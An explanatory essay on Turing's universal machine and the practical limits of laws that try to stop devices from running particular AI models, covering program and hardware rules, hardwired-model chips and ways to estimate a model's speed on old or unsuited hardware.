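# Universal computation and the limits of restricting what a device can compute

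## What makes a computer universal

A universal machine is one that can carry out any computation, given a description of that computation as data. Laptops, phones and servers are universal machines, within the limits of their memory. The same phone can play chess, edit a photograph or fill in a tax return without any change to its hardware. The English mathematician Alan Turing worked out the theory in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), about a decade before engineers had electronic computers to apply it to.

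The theory matters for law because an AI model is a computation. A government that wants to stop computers from running a particular model, or a class of models, is trying to block one computation on machines designed to perform all of them. In one sense that is hopeless, but Turing's result is narrower than people often think, and how much trouble it makes for such a rule depends on exactly what it guarantees.

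### A tape and a table of rules

In 1936 the word "computer" meant a person, usually a clerk who did long calculations by fixed rules with pencil and paper. Turing wanted to prove that no such routine could solve a famous problem in logic, the *Entscheidungsproblem* or decision problem, so he needed an exact definition of a routine. He reduced the clerk's job to what is now called a Turing machine. A tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, replaces the paper, and a finite set of states replaces the clerk's states of mind. The machine scans one square at a time. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction in which to move one square, and the state to enter next.

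Turing's first example used four states and printed 0 and 1 alternately forever. A machine that adds is more instructive to run by hand, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a small one. It represents a number n as a row of n + 1 ones, so zero is a single 1, and it separates the two numbers being added with a 0. Blank squares count as 0.

| State | Scanned square holds 0 | Scanned square holds 1 |
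|---|---|---|
| 1 | (does not arise) | write 0, move right, go to state 2 |
| 2 | write 1, move right, go to state 3 | write 1, move right, stay in state 2 |
| 3 | write 0, move right, go to state 4 | write 1, move left, stay in state 3 |
| 4 | (does not arise) | write 0, move right, halt |

To add 1 and 1, the machine starts on the leftmost 1 of a tape holding two ones, a zero and two more ones. Parentheses mark the scanned square.

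| Steps taken | State | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (1) 1 0 1 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 (1) 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 1 (0) 1 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 1 1 (1) 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 1 (1) 1 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 (1) 1 1 1 |
| 6 | 3 | (0) 1 1 1 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 (1) 1 1 1 |
| 8 | halt | 0 0 (1) 1 1 |

Filling the gap between the two rows leaves one long row with two ones too many, so one is erased from each end. Three ones remain, which represent the number 2. A person could follow the table correctly without knowing that it had anything to do with addition.

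### One machine that imitates the others

The adding machine can only add. Multiplication needs a different table, but it doesn't need a different machine. Turing saw that a table is a finite piece of writing, so it can be stored on a tape, where a single machine can read and follow it.

Turing first wrote a machine's table of rules in a standard notation. State 3 becomes D followed by three As, symbol 2 becomes D followed by two Cs, and L, R and N stand for left, right and no move. The rule "in state 1, on a blank square, print symbol 1, move right, go to state 2" becomes DADDCRDAA. Replacing each letter with a digit turns this into 313325311. The whole table for his machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately becomes a single 47-digit number.

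The universal machine starts with such a description at one end of its tape. Beyond it, the machine records what the described machine would be doing as a series of snapshots, each giving the contents of the described machine's tape, its position on that tape, and its current state. To produce the next snapshot, the universal machine reads the state and scanned symbol from the latest one, searches the description for the rule that begins with that pair, and copies the snapshot further along with the change that the rule prescribes. It then repeats these steps. For example, if the description is that of the adding machine and the latest snapshot has state 2 on a 0, the matching rule is "write 1, move right, go to state 3", so the next snapshot has a 1 in that place and state 3 one square to the right. All of this consists of finding, comparing, copying and erasing marks, which a fixed table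 can direct. The same machine can subtract if its tape holds the description of a subtracting machine instead.

Programmers now use the idea daily under other names. An emulator is a program that makes one machine behave like another. For example, an emulator that plays thirty-year-old console games on a laptop keeps a copy of the console's memory, looks up the console's next instruction, makes the change it calls for, and moves on to the next. An interpreter does the same for a programming language, with lines of program text in place of the console's instructions. Both follow Turing's cycle of snapshot, lookup and update, and both lose speed because each step of the imitated machine takes several steps on the real one.

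Two consequences matter for any attempt at restriction. To show that a device is universal, nobody has to write every program for it. One emulator of one machine already known to be universal is enough, because everything that runs on the second machine then runs on the first. And the threshold is low. Yurii Rogozhin found a universal machine with four states and six symbols whose table has only 22 rules. A device can be very crude and still clear that bar, so a regulator cannot expect cheap or old computers to fall below it. (Turing himself put the universal machine to a different use. He proved with it that some questions about what programs do have no general method of answer, which matters to anyone who hopes to inspect programs before they run.)

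### How far "any computation" reaches

Turing proved that his universal machine can compute whatever any Turing machine can compute. The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is the larger claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an effective method as a finite set of exact instructions that produces its result in a finite number of steps and that a person could in principle follow with pencil and paper, without ingenuity.

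The claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method is called a thesis and not a theorem because there is no proof that some exact list of features captures everything a person does when calculating by rote. The usual explanation is that "effective method" is an informal notion, but that alone doesn't rule out a proof. The converse, that every Turing machine's table amounts to an effective method, uses the same notion and is easy to prove, because a patient clerk can follow the table. Turing offered a list of the clerk's features. The clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols, takes in a limited number of squares at a glance, and has only finitely many relevant states of mind. From this list he argued that a machine could do the clerk's work. Whether the list is right is a matter of judgement, and Turing admitted that all arguments on the point are "fundamentally, appeals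 to intuition". In 2008 Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich published a proof from four axioms, but someone still has to accept that the axioms describe effective calculation.

There is still strong evidence that Turing's definition covers every function calculable by rule. Church's definition looked nothing like Turing's but picked out exactly the same functions, as did every later attempt at an exact definition. The logician Georg Kreisel objected that the definitions could agree because they share a mistake. The primitive recursive functions, a class defined in 1923, might have seemed to include everything calculable by rule until Wilhelm Ackermann described a calculable function outside the class in 1928. In ninety years, nobody has found a calculable function that Turing's definition leaves out.

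The doubts hardly matter for AI models. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Paul and Patricia Churchland all credited Turing with more than he proved. Dennett, for example, credited him with proving that the universal machine can match any computer of any architecture. It is still an open question whether physics permits a device that no Turing machine can imitate. But the AI models now in use run on digital chips, which step through finite lists of instructions and change finite strings of bits. A Turing machine can reproduce each of those steps, so the argument requires only what Turing proved.

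### Real devices have finite memory

A system is Turing-complete if, given unlimited memory, it can express every computation that a universal machine can perform. Virtually all programming languages in use meet this definition. Turing's definition of "computable" assumes an endless tape and sets no limit on time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both assumptions are deliberate, because they keep the definition from excluding a function merely for lack of memory or time. As a result, some functions count as computable even though computing them would need more memory than could be built from all the atoms in the universe.

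No actual device is fully universal. A phone can run any program, but only if the program and its working data fit in the storage the phone can reach. This limit matters in practice for AI models. A model made up of eight billion numbers, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, which is a thousand times the memory of a controller chip with 16 megabytes.

The relevant limit is the storage a device can reach, which may be much more than it was sold with. If a controller with little memory can read a memory card, it can fetch a slice of a large model, do the arithmetic for that slice, save the result, and fetch the next. Turing's clerk does the same when he puts a full sheet in the drawer and takes a clean one. So a small memory rules out a large model only if nobody can extend the device's storage. Otherwise, the model runs slowly because the device has to fetch so much data.

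### From a logic gate to a neuron

A current AI model consists of weights, which are stored numbers (also called parameters), and a fixed arithmetic procedure that uses them. Running a finished model to get an output is called inference, and one run through the procedure is called a forward pass. In a language model, the program splits the input text into tokens, each about the length of a short word, and replaces every token with a list of numbers. It then multiplies and adds these numbers using the weights to produce a score for each token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If it picks at random, the random digits are additional data on the tape.

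This requires no special hardware, because the arithmetic can be built from NAND gates. A NAND gate is a circuit with two input bits and one output bit. The output is 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Henry Sheffer showed in 1913 that this operation alone can express every function of logic. For example, NOT is the NAND of a bit with itself, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and AND is NAND followed by NOT.

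Adding a column of binary digits means adding two bits, *a* and *b*, and a carry *c* from the column to the right. Nine NANDs do it:

```
p     = NAND(a, b)
q     = NAND(NAND(a, p), NAND(b, p))
r     = NAND(q, c)
sum   = NAND(NAND(q, r), NAND(c, r))
carry = NAND(p, r)
```

If *a* and *b* are both 1 and there is no incoming carry, *p* is 0, *q* is 0 and *r* is 1. The sum bit is 0 and the carry is 1, giving binary 10, which is 2. Eight of these one-bit adders, each passing its carry to the next, add two eight-bit numbers using 72 gates.

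Such a row of adders can also handle negative numbers if the numbers wrap round at 256, as an old car's mileage counter does at its maximum. Minus 12 is then represented as 244, which is 256 minus 12. Adding 30 and 244 gives 274. The row drops the ninth bit, worth 256, which leaves 18, the correct answer to 30 minus 12.

A multiplier does long multiplication in binary, which is easier than the school version because each digit is 0 or 1. For example, 6 times 5 is 110 times 101 in binary. The last digit of 101 is 1, so 110 is written down as a row. The middle digit is 0, so it adds no row. The first digit is 1, so 110 is written again, shifted two places to the left, as 11000. The two rows add up to 11110, which is 30. In the circuit, AND gates control whether each row appears, and adders add the rows.

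A dot product takes two lists of equal length, multiplies them pair by pair and adds up the results. An artificial neuron is a dot product of inputs and weights, followed by some simple function. A common choice of function keeps positive results as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a neuron has the weights 6 and −4. For the inputs 5 and 3 it computes

6 × 5 + (−4) × 3 = 30 − 12 = 18,

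and the output is 18. For the inputs 5 and 8 the sum is 30 − 32 = −2, and the output is 0. The replacement by zero needs only a few more gates, because in the wrap-round scheme every negative number begins with a 1, and that bit can switch off all the others.

A large model repeats this pattern across a vast number of neurons. Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and its outputs feed the next layer. Weights are mostly fractions, which a program can store as whole numbers with an agreed scale (6.1 as 61 tenths) or in the binary form of scientific notation that most chips use. Language models also use a few functions such as exponentials and square roots, which a program can compute to any accuracy it needs with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For example, the first four terms of the standard series for *e* to the power 0.5 are 1 + 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.0208, which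 add up to about 1.646, close to the true value of about 1.649.

Chips designed for AI contain thousands of multipliers that work at the same time. A processor with no multiplier can compute the same products through repeated addition, and one without an adder could run the nine NAND lines above as a program. If the machines round in the same places and add in the same order, their outputs match to the last bit. A model is therefore just as capable on a slow computer as on a fast one, and only takes longer to answer. Unsuitable hardware can make a forbidden model less harmful only by slowing it down.

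### Training is more of the same arithmetic

The weights 6 and −4 are arbitrary. In a real model, training sets the weights through a much larger computation. The program runs the model on an example, compares the output with the correct output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose the neuron gave 18 for the inputs 5 and 3 when it should have given 20, a shortfall of 2. A standard rule changes each weight by the shortfall times that weight's input times a small step size, here 0.01. The first weight goes up by 2 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.1, to 6.1, and the second by 2 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.06, to −3.94. The output is now 30.5 − 11.82 = 18.68, which is closer to 20. Language models train this way on enormous amounts of text, where the right output is the token that came next. Training, like inference, uses only multiplication and addition, so a universal machine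 with enough storage can train any model it can run. The difference is that training takes far more operations, where an operation is one addition or one multiplication.

### What universality does not supply

Turing's theorem places no limit on how long a computation may take. In principle, a clerk could run a language model by hand, but a model with eight billion weights multiplies nearly all of them once for every token. At one multiplication a second, that would take about 250 years per token, not counting the additions. The devices that a rule might cover fall between the clerk and a data centre in speed. With enough storage, any of them could perform the forbidden computation, so the useful question is how long it would take.

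Storage is also a physical limit. The theorem assumes that the tape can grow as long as the computation requires, but in practice someone has to buy and connect more disks, which takes money and time.

A universal machine can imitate another machine only after someone has put that machine's description on its tape, and a model's description includes its weights. A program could in principle list every possible set of weights, but nobody will find a working model by searching through them. A 16-gigabyte file is 128 billion bits long, so there are 2 to the power of 128 billion possible files of that length. People who want to run a model must copy the weights from someone who has them or train their own. A rule that kept the weights secret would not depend on any limit on what computers can do.

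Training one's own model requires the last item, the data. A universal machine could print every possible text in order of length, and the output would include the books, web pages and conversations that developers train on. But nothing in the machine would distinguish them from the gibberish around them. That information has to come from the people who wrote the texts and the people who collected them.

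## What a rule can forbid, and why removing one program is hard

To run a forbidden model, a person needs its weights, somewhere to store them, a machine and enough time. Lawmakers can try to take away any of these, or they can instead punish what the person does with the output. Universality is an obstacle to only some of these choices.

A hardware rule restricts which computers, or how many, people may make, sell, own or connect. Since 2022, the United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China. A rule can also depend on the amount of computing, regardless of its purpose. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations. A program rule restricts which software a computer may run or people may share. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans the distribution of programs made to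 break copy protection, and proposed bills would require 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. Lawmakers can also restrict how people use a program's results. The AI Act forbids employers to use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, though the same software may be lawful in other settings.

A customs officer can count chips without knowing what they will run, and a labour inspector can ask an employer what a piece of software is for. Neither has to tell one program from another inside a machine. A rule against certain programs does require telling them apart, because the computer must still run everything else.

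### Whom, for how long, and at what cost

Whether a rule works depends on whom it must stop. Copy protection on films had to hold against the most skilled person who tried to break it, because once one person posted the file, everyone else could download it. A rule meant to keep a model out of insurance companies can succeed even if hobbyists ignore it. Model weights can also spread from a single leaked copy, but running a large model takes substantial hardware, so a leak doesn't let everyone use it.

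The rule also needs a time horizon. If a model can exploit a weakness that engineers expect to fix within a year, a rule that holds for eighteen months is enough, but it isn't enough if the danger is permanent.

A rule with a narrow target can also do great harm to lawful uses. In 2002 US Senator Ernest "Fritz" Hollings proposed the CBDTPA, a bill to make copy-restriction technology compulsory in new digital media devices. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, kept a running list of products that met the bill's definition. The October 2002 archive of the list at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP, 2002) includes audio greeting cards, aircraft intercoms, talking pill bottles for people with poor sight, and a six-inch hamster doll that sings "Kung Fu Fighting". The bill left the choice of technology to a regulator or an industry group. Felten complained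 on his blog, Freedom to Tinker, that this let supporters avoid hard questions about the bill's effects by invoking a perfect solution that did not yet exist. The bill never became law.

### The case against program rules

Felten made a more general argument in response to a conference in Washington that same month. A participant had summed up the view there of the general-purpose computer as a threat "not only to copyright but to our entire future". In CITP's *The Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer*, Felten replied that a designer can build either a machine that does everything any other computer can do or a special-purpose device limited to a tiny fraction of the interesting computations. "There's no in-between", he wrote. He added that every well-educated computer scientist knew why this was true, but that he had no simple explanation for anyone else, and he asked his readers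 for one.

In an analogy that Felten published in CITP's *Kling*, the economist Arnold Kling compared designing a limited-purpose computer to designing "a language that can express only some thoughts but not others". Felten thought the analogy nearly perfect, because a computer's instruction set is a language. A processor without a multiply instruction can still multiply by adding repeatedly, just as someone forbidden to say "knife" can say "a blade with a handle". To make the idea of a knife inexpressible, a censor would have to remove so many ordinary words that people could no longer discuss everyday subjects.

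Felten answered objections from two readers on Freedom to Tinker. Seth Finkelstein argued that a language could regulate speech by making some things extremely difficult to say. Felten replied that some programmer would write a library, a reusable piece of code that does the difficult thing on request, much as a speaker coins a word and teaches it to others. This is a good answer if the difficulty is in writing the program, because one person's work then serves everyone, but a poor one if the difficulty is in running it. A library that multiplies by repeated addition is still slow, however easy it is to call. Roundabout speech takes a few extra seconds, whereas roundabout arithmetic can turn a one-second computation into one that takes a week. Finkelstein's objection is therefore stronger for large AI models than it was for speech.

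The other reader, Eric Albert, thought that technology might make restrictions on online speech enforceable. Felten allowed that some restrictions might become more accurate over time, but said he had argued that mass censorship "necessarily causes huge collateral damage", not that it was impossible. A defender of a program rule could try to answer that argument by showing that a particular rule does little damage.

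In his talk *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow said that lawmakers judge a rule partly by whether it will work and partly by its effects on everything else. They rely on rules of thumb that serve them well for most technologies. They can ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without one is still a car. They would not try to stop bank robbers by regulating wheels, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. In Doctorow's view, a computer that can't run one particular program is more like a robber-proof wheel than a car without a phone, even though software looks like a feature that a manufacturer can leave out.

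Companies sell "appliances" that run only approved software, such as games consoles and music players. Doctorow argues that manufacturers build these by taking a machine that can run any program and adding software that stops its owner from installing programs, seeing which ones are running or ending them. An appliance, he said, "is a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". His worst example was a hidden program that Sony put on six million audio CDs. Once on a customer's computer, it watched for attempts to read the sound files, blocked them and concealed its own presence.

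"Spyware" is a loaded word here, because a restriction doesn't have to be secret. Secrecy made Sony's behaviour worse, but a buyer can know about a restriction and accept it, as console owners mostly do when a console runs only code that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. Either way, the device still has the forbidden ability, and the rule works only as long as the added restriction holds.

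Doctorow went further and predicted that bans on programs would be "wholly ineffective as a means of prevention and remedy". His evidence came from copy protection. In the days of floppy disks, lawful buyers lost the use of their backups, gave up scarce sockets to authentication plugs and carried bulky manuals to prove that they owned the software. People who copied the software patched out the check, and later they shared the patches over networks. This is good evidence that copy protection mainly burdened people who had paid. It is weaker evidence that a ban on running large AI models would fail, because running a large model takes a great deal of computing, while copying a file takes almost none.

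### Languages that cannot loop forever

Mathematically, there is a middle ground between the general-purpose machine and the narrow gadget, contrary to Felten's claim. A Turing-complete language needs some way to repeat a step until a condition holds, with no limit on the number of repetitions. A designer can leave that out and keep only counted loops, in which the program fixes the number of repetitions before the loop begins. Every program in such a language eventually stops.

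The difference shows in a procedure that starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 this takes 10 steps, and starting from 27 it takes 111. In an ordinary language, the programmer writes "repeat until the number is 1". With counted loops, the programmer must set a limit, say 1,000 steps, and the program must report failure if it hits the limit before reaching 1.

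Languages like this are in wide use. Bitcoin's language for setting payment conditions has no loops. Linux lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system, for instance to filter network traffic, but rejects any that it cannot show will end. The basic form of SQL, the standard language for querying databases, has no open-ended repetition. Programs limited to counted loops and simple arithmetic compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, which do not include Ackermann's function.

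What such a language loses is the ability to interpret itself. Suppose that every program in it takes one number and returns one number, and give each program a number of its own. Suppose also that someone has written an interpreter U in the same language, so that U(p, x) is the output of program p on input x. Then it is easy to write a program D that runs any program on its own number and adds one:

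D(p) = U(p, p) + 1.

D also has a number, d. Running D on d gives D(d) = U(d, d) + 1. By definition, U(d, d) is the output of program d on input d, which is D(d). So D(d) would equal D(d) + 1, which is impossible, and U cannot exist. (In a Turing-complete language the contradiction disappears, because D can run forever on d and return nothing.) A language with only counted loops is therefore not universal, yet it can sort lists, calculate wages and encrypt messages, which is far more than the tiny fraction that Felten allowed to anything short of a full computer.

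This middle ground is of little use to a regulator, however. A programmer can write a counted loop that imitates one step of any chosen machine and repeats it 10^30 times, doing nothing once the imitated machine has halted. At a billion steps a second, the loop would run for more than 30 trillion years. With enough memory, it can carry out any computation anyone will ever wait for at that speed, so giving up open-ended loops loses nothing in practice. Some systems also cap the total number of steps at a low figure. Unlike the ban on open-ended loops, the cap does restrict what people can compute in practice, but it applies to every long computation, harmless or not.

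AI models can run on counted loops alone, without the trick with the enormous ceiling. One forward pass takes a number of steps that depends on the model's size and the length of the input, and both are known before the pass starts. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024, has 32 main layers, and every question passes through all 32, however hard it is. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) makes a related point about transformers, the design behind most language models. If the numbers inside a transformer have limited precision, then with enough processors working in parallel, a pass takes the same time however long the input is.

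The clearest demonstration is a language model that runs as database queries. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible and Portable LLM Inference by Compiling Computational Graphs into SQL*, built a program that translates models of the Llama 3 family into SQL. The basic step is the dot product. To compute the neuron from the previous section, a database would hold one table with the inputs 5 and 3 and another with the weights 6 and −4, each with a column of slot numbers. One query then matches the slots, multiplies and adds:

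```
SELECT SUM(inputs.value * weights.value)
FROM inputs JOIN weights ON inputs.slot = weights.slot
```

The result is 30 − 12 = 18, as before. A real model has too many weights to store one per row, so Sun and colleagues cut them into slices and stored one slice per row. They added short functions of their own to the database for some of the arithmetic on slices. Each stage of the model became a query that feeds only later queries, so the whole pass contains no open-ended loop. It was also reasonably quick for cheap hardware. When memory was scarce, their version generated tokens up to 30 times faster than other software for ordinary processors, partly because databases are already good at fetching large tables from disk piece by piece.

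To write a whole answer, the program repeats the pass once per token until the model produces a stop marker. A counted loop can do this in place of an open-ended one, because chatbots already impose a maximum length. So a device could still run a chatbot even if a regulator removed Turing-completeness from every programming language on it.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, proved that a language model becomes a universal computer when it runs in an open-ended loop that feeds its output back in as input. They converted a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols into 1,857 rules for rewriting a string. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols of the string, adds one or two symbols to the end as the matching rule prescribes, and moves forward one symbol. They then found a prompt that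 made an already trained model, Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, apply all 1,857 rules correctly. Since the rules simulate a universal machine, the model with that prompt can too, provided that the string can grow. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, had done the same with a Google model and 2,027 rules.

Lewandowski and colleagues also got the result from untrained networks with random weights, after training a separate translator to convert the symbols into a form the networks handled correctly. So an untrained network with a loop around it is universal, even though it can't write a sentence. Universality is therefore separate from being a capable AI model. A rule that limits a trained model to a single pass removes its universality but leaves its capability largely intact, since it can still recognise a face or predict the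 next word.

### A chip with one model in its wiring

A chip that can run only one model is the opposite extreme from a general-purpose computer. Taalas, a company in Toronto, launched such a chip, the HC1, in February 2026. It has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits and produces about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, or a 500-token page in about 0.03 seconds. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), that is 73 times the rate of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip, at a tenth of the power.

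Most AI chips keep the weights in separate memory and fetch them for every token. Taalas instead stores them in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes in the pattern of the chip's wiring. Ljubisa Bajic, the company's chief executive, said in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) that a single transistor can store a four-bit weight and multiply by it. The chip has 53 billion transistors, and its card draws about 200 watts. To fit the model on the chip, Taalas rounded the weights to three or six bits each. Bajic acknowledges in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that this reduces quality somewhat compared with the same model on a graphics processor.

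No software can replace these weights. The chip is a real exception to Doctorow's account of appliances, because it cannot run other models at full speed and so needs no restriction to prevent that. But its behaviour can still change. The user chooses the input text and can adjust how much of it the model takes into account. The chip also has some rewritable memory, which holds intermediate results and can hold LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights whose effect the chip adds to that of the fixed ones. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights (about 16.8 million numbers), a typical adapter might consist of two strips of 4,096 by 16, which together contain 131,072 numbers, under 1 per cent of the block. Developers use adapters to change a model's style or specialise it in a subject, and the same method can change which requests it refuses. An inspector who approved the wired-in model would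 therefore not have approved everything the chip might do.

In theory, even this chip could be a universal computer, if its model can follow rewriting rules as accurately as the model that Lewandowski and colleagues used. But it would be too slow to be practical. Each rule takes at least two output tokens, one for the new symbol and one for the stop marker, so the chip could apply at most about 8,500 rules a second, while an ordinary processor carries out billions of instructions a second. The Next Platform describes a server that holds ten HC1 cards and two conventional processors. It would be easier to get around the chip's limits by using those processors, which can run any program that fits in their memory.

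Changing the model itself requires manufacturing a new chip, but this is less of an obstacle than it sounds. SiliconANGLE reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ from one model to the next. Taalas says a new model takes two months to reach silicon, though Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, presumed in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (2026) that it would take a long time. A Taalas vice president told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as ordering a customised chip in reasonable volume. Model size isn't much of an obstacle either, since the next generation is meant to hold 20 billion weights per chip, and a model with a trillion weights would need about 50 chips.

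A government could in principle approve certain models and allow only chips with those models built into the wiring. Inspectors would enforce this hardware rule at the factory, but it would not affect the billions of general-purpose computers already in use. Building models into the wiring would also make some mistakes harder to undo. If a model proved dangerous after its chips had shipped, no update could remove it, and officials would have to find and collect the chips.

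### What generality costs

Taalas's speed is an extreme case of a familiar trade-off between generality and efficiency. Kelly's lecture notes from Imperial College London, *The stored program concept and the Turing Tax* (2025), define the "Turing tax" as the performance, money or energy lost by using a general-purpose device instead of a special-purpose one for the same job.

To multiply 6 by 5, a general-purpose processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it as "multiply". It reads the 6 and the 5 from its registers, which are small stores for numbers in current use. It sends them to an arithmetic unit that can also add and subtract, sets the unit to multiply, and puts the answer in another register for the next instruction to use. A chip built for this one neuron needs only a multiplier and a wire that carries the result straight to the adder. Kelly counts everything else as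 tax: the storage and fetching of instructions, the registers, the switches that route data, and the arithmetic unit's unused functions.

People accepted the inefficiency of general-purpose chips for decades because those chips kept improving so fast. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, explain this as an economic cycle. Better processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for further improvements. A special-purpose chip had to earn back its design costs, about $80 million for a chip made with the leading technology of 2018, from a much smaller market. It also lost its advantage quickly. When ordinary processors improved by 48 per cent a year, they took less than two years to catch up with a chip that had started out twice as fast.

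From 2008 to 2013 the improvement was only 8 per cent a year, and at that rate catching up takes nine years. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many special-purpose chips someone would have to build to recover the investment.

| Speed advantage of the special chip | Ordinary chips improve 48% a year | Ordinary chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | about 83,000 chips | about 15,000 chips |
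| 2 times | about 1,000,000 chips | about 81,000 chips |

Once the threshold falls this far, more buyers switch to specialized chips. The market for ordinary processors then grows more slowly, less money goes into improving them, and still more buyers have a reason to switch. Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to split into a fast lane for tasks that have specialized chips and a slow lane for everything else.

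Not every task can move to a special chip. A task gains most from one if many of its calculations can run at once, if they follow a regular pattern, if they need few trips to memory and if rough numbers are good enough. Neural networks fit most of this description very well. Generating text for a single user needs many trips to memory, but Taalas's design eliminates them. Nvidia estimated in 2017 that one image-recognition network ran at least 35 times faster on a graphics processor than on an ordinary one. Databases are a poor fit for special chips, so a language model that runs as SQL queries on an ordinary server is slow.

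In AI, events since 2021 have gone as Thompson and Spanuth predicted. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license technology from Groq, a designer of inference chips, in a deal reported at $20 billion. In June 2026, Shilov reported in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* that OpenAI's first chip took nine months to develop. AMD (2026) announced in August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulators' approval, and planned to combine Taalas's technology with its own graphics processors.

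This trend doesn't reduce what ordinary computers can do, and Thompson and Spanuth explicitly deny that computers will "forget" any calculations. It does widen the gap between the best hardware for a model and whatever else a person might own. If a rule reaches the special chips, people who break it must use substitute hardware, meaning any device outside the rule's reach that can do the forbidden computation. That hardware falls further behind as the special chips improve. But a model that runs acceptably on an ordinary laptop today will still run on it when better chips exist, so the widening gap doesn't help enforce a ban on models that small.

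## How to estimate a model's speed on hardware not built for it

A rule that restricts hardware works only if the substitutes people can still use are too slow for what they want to do. Anyone who knows a model's size and a machine's operations per second and memory bandwidth can estimate how fast the model would run on it, usually to within a factor of about three, without running anything. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the machine can move from memory to its arithmetic units.

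### The estimate in four steps

1. Count the arithmetic. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model needs about two operations per weight. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and then only those active weights (or active parameters) count.
2. Count the bytes. The machine has to fetch every active weight again for every token, so multiply the number of active weights by the bytes each one takes up.
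3. Divide the operations by the machine's operations per second, and the bytes by its bandwidth. If some of the weights don't fit in memory and stay on disk, use the disk's speed for those.
4. Combine the two times. If the machine fetches the next weights while it computes with the current ones, the slower job sets the time per token. If it does one job after the other, add them.

For example, Llama 3.1 8B at two bytes per weight needs 16 billion operations and 16 GB of data per token. A laptop that performs 400 billion operations and moves 80 GB per second would take 0.04 seconds for the arithmetic and 0.2 seconds for the data. That gives five tokens per second if the two overlap completely and 4.2 if they don't overlap at all. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* uses the same quantities to put lower and upper bounds on running time. Making the arithmetic ten times faster would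 barely increase this laptop's speed, but storing each weight in one byte would roughly double it.

Data movement is usually the bottleneck when one person uses a model on modern hardware. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) explains that a chip must spend most of its time waiting if it performs only two operations on each number it fetches. In *Inference Arithmetic*, Finn gives an example of data-centre hardware that could use each weight for 295 tokens in the time it takes to fetch it, but generating a single answer uses the weight for only one token per fetch.

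All the tokens of a prompt are available at once, so the machine can fetch a weight and use it for many tokens. Arithmetic then limits the speed. In Finn's example, a model with 69 billion weights processes a 1,024-token prompt in 36.6 milliseconds, less time than it needs to generate three tokens. Old processors have much less spare arithmetic capacity, so they can take longer to process a long prompt than to generate the answer.

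The estimate leaves out the KV cache, the stored data about the conversation so far that a model reads to generate each new token. The cache hardly matters in a short exchange but can grow larger than the weights in a very long one. Apart from this omission, the four steps work for any machine, including rewirable chips and computers built inside the game Minecraft, though training needs a separate calculation.

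### A Pentium II with Windows 98

In *Running Llama on Windows 98*, the AI company EXO Labs reports running two small language models on a Pentium II computer with 128 MB of memory. The model with 260,000 weights produced 39.31 tokens a second, and the one with 15 million produced 1.03. EXO Labs estimated that Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights, would produce 0.0093 tokens a second. It timed a piece of the model that fitted in memory, measured how fast the disk could be read, and extrapolated to the full model.

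EXO Labs doesn't give the processor's clock speed, so the estimate of the machine's arithmetic speed has to come from the result for the 15-million-weight model. At two operations per weight, that model needs 30 million operations per token. The machine took 0.97 seconds per token, so it did about 31 million operations a second. Arithmetic rather than memory limited the speed, because a Pentium II's memory could deliver the model's weights, about 60 MB, several times a second.

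At the same rate, the 260,000-weight model should produce 59 tokens a second. It produced 39, so the estimate was about 50% too high. Very small models tend to run slower than estimated because the work the estimate ignores, such as choosing and printing each token, makes up a larger share of the total.

For a billion weights, the arithmetic alone would take 65 seconds per token. EXO Labs' extrapolated figure works out to 108 seconds per token, or about 15 hours for a 500-token answer, and even that may be optimistic. If the large model used four bytes per weight, as the program's small models do, it would take up 4 GB, and the machine would have to read nearly all of it from disk for every token. To fit that into the 43 seconds left after the arithmetic, the disk would have to read more than 90 MB a second, and PC disks of the late 1990s read perhaps 15. At that speed, a 500-token answer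 would take almost two days. The 15-hour figure is more plausible if the weights were compressed to one byte each and the machine read them while doing the arithmetic.

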